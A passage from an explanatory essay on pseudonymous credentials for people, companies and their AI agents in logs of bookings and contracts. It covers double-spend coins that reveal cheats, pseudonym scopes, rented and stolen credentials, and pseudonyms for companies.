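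The digital rights group epicenter.works objected to plans for a "Pseudonym Provider" that could link pseudonyms to real identities. It called this an unnecessary and dangerous addition to the law.

### Coins that identify a cheat

If Alice has only one pseudonym, the log can prove that she promised a room twice, but the airlines still don't know whom to sue. Electronic cash offers a way to reveal only the names of cheats. In 1988, David Chaum, Amos Fiat and Moni Naor designed digital coins that a bank could trace to their owner only if the owner spent the same coin twice.

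Later versions do this with a little algebra. Each coin contains, in hidden form, a number $u$ that identifies its owner to the bank and a random number $k$. When the owner pays, the shop chooses a number $c$, and the owner has to reply with

$$y = k + cu.$$

One reply does not reveal $u$, because $k$ could be anything. If the owner spends the same coin at another shop, which chooses $c'$ and receives $y'$, the bank can combine the replies:

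$$u = \frac{y - y'}{c - c'}.$$

Suppose $u$ is 7 and $k$ is 20. A shop that chooses 3 receives 41, and one that chooses 5 receives 55. The replies differ by 14 and the choices by 2, so $u$ is $14/2 = 7$. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large prime, and the owner also has to prove that each reply uses the numbers hidden in the coin.

Ruffing and colleagues' deposits rely on similar algebra, but a person can avoid the penalty there by using a second key, which has its own secret. Here the issuer could put the same $u$ into everything a person signs. A log could treat "room 12 on 3 June" like a coin and have Alice's wallet compute $k$ from her seed and that description. The buyer's name and the terms would determine $c$. If Alice promised the room to two airlines, even through two agents with different keys, the log could calculate $u$ and the issuer could look up her name. She would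 stay anonymous as long as she promised each room only once.

This could also work for exclusivity, which a record of assets handles badly. The pump manufacturer's promises to Ash and Birch would both come under "exclusive bearing supplier for 2027", so together they would reveal its identity. But an ordinary purchase from Cedar would not reveal it, because the manufacturer would not be making a second promise of exclusivity.

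The main drawback is that the algebra reveals the owner's name whether the conflict was fraud or an accident. If a guest cancels and Alice resells the room under the same description, she reveals her name. She could add a booking number to the description, but then a dishonest owner could invent a new number for every sale. To prevent that, the log would have to issue the numbers, and only after the first buyer confirmed the cancellation. A software fault could also permanently reveal an honest owner's name.

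SpruceID suggests using identity trusts instead, which are regulated intermediaries, such as banks, that know who an agent's principal is and disclose it only under legal process. A trust could listen to Alice's explanation before naming her, but she would have to rely on it to keep her identity secret otherwise. A trust seems the better choice for hotel bookings, where cancellations are common and the sums can justify a legal claim.

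### All of a party's agents in one arena

*Toward Web 4.0* notes that proof of personhood doesn't transfer directly to AI agents, because they can be copied with almost no effort. The limit therefore has to apply to their principal. Reid and colleagues recommend at most one root credential per human principal, and a link from each agent that lets others see when several agents share a principal. Alice's agents could each have a key, but the log should accept a key only if Alice has authorised it under her pseudonym for that log.

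The rule fails if the log also accepts another kind of identifier. With both a personal pseudonym and a company credential, Alice could promise the same room once as herself and again as her company. Temporary pseudonyms cause a similar problem. In Porcelli's ideal system, each person has one pseudonym per site, but it changes after a set period to protect their privacy. Alice could sell her June rooms in March and sell them again in April under her next pseudonym. So in a log of bookings, a pseudonym has to last at least as long as the promises made under it.

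The log's designers also have to decide how much business each pseudonym covers. Friedman and Resnick use eBay as an example. An arena could be its auctions of Beanie Babies (a collectible toy), all its auctions, or every auction on the internet. A wider arena gives buyers more history to judge a seller by, but makes it easier to connect activities that the seller wants to keep separate. The pump manufacturer faces the same choice:

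| Arena | Example of a conflict it misses | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing contracts in one log | Another exclusive promise in a different log | How many bearings an unnamed buyer wants |
| Bearing contracts in all logs | An exclusive promise filed under "motor parts" | The buyer's whole demand for bearings |
| All purchasing | A broken promise not to bid against a partner | Production plans, from orders for steel, motors and bearings |
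| All business | None, if every promise is in a log | Customers, plans and probably the company's name |

In the design by Mayrhofer and colleagues, each website can request pseudonyms only for its own scope, so arenas tend to be narrow. As with pairwise identifiers, this protects privacy but prevents two logs from matching the manufacturer's promises to Ash and Birch. To match them, the logs' operators would have to agree on a shared scope, and the wallets would have to allow it.

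### Borrowed, stolen and lost credentials

A party limited to one identifier can still use somebody else's. Idena verified people by having them all take a test at the same time, but according to Porcelli, its members rented out their keys to "puppeteers". This suggests that Friedman and Resnick were wrong to expect most people to be very reluctant to lend their real identities.

Porcelli's system can't distinguish a rented token from one that a person has given to their own agent. The limit of one identity per site may still discourage people who need a site from renting out their identity, because they then couldn't use the site themselves. But Alice's cousin, who has no rooms to sell, gives up nothing by lending Alice a credential, and Alice needs only one lender, while a spammer might need thousands.

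Adler and colleagues suggest regular checks that a credential is still with its original holder. These would catch many thieves, but a cousin who willingly lent a credential can turn up for the check. Revealing identities after double use wouldn't help either, because each credential has been used for only one promise. Making lenders liable for any broken promise might be more effective, because the cousin would risk having to compensate an airline for forty rooms.

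A thief who copies Alice's seed can make promises in her name and compute her pseudonym on every other site, which exposes what she did there in the past.

Replacing a credential is difficult for the same reason that the limit works. If Alice only loses her phone, she can restore the seed from a backup and get the same pseudonyms again. If a thief has the seed, she needs a new credential, but an issuer that keeps no link between people and their credentials doesn't know which one to cancel. If it gives Alice a replacement immediately, a dishonest owner could report a false theft and end up with two credentials. If it makes her wait until the old one expires, an honest guesthouse might be unable to take bookings for months. An issuer that keeps an encrypted link can identify the old credential and cancel it, but this gives owners less privacy. As with company keys, the log also has to attach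 the old record to the new pseudonym.

### From people to companies

These methods work for people because nobody can create a second self. A company's official credential could contain a seed, which the company would use to compute one pseudonym per log, hiding its name from rivals. But its owner could form another company for £100 and get another seed.

The log could instead require a pseudonym computed from the credential of the person who controls the company. Two Delaware companies with the same owner would then have the same pseudonym, even though no public register connects them. This suits small firms, but many large companies have no single controlling owner, and a sale would change a company's pseudonym. Using employees' credentials would be worse, because one company would have several pseudonyms and unrelated clients of the same broker might share one.

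Companies are also harder to keep anonymous than people. If only one hotel in town has a ballroom for 300 guests, its first offer identifies it, and guests need its address anyway. Mayrhofer and colleagues also exclude dealings where the law requires a customer's real name.

Pseudonyms may be more useful to buyers. The pump manufacturer could ask for prices anonymously and reveal its name only to the supplier it chooses. Everyone else would see a pseudonym and could still check the manufacturer's promises for conflicts. But once Ash knows which pseudonym belongs to the manufacturer, it can read everything else the manufacturer has promised in that arena, and the cryptography doesn't prevent Ash from telling a rival.
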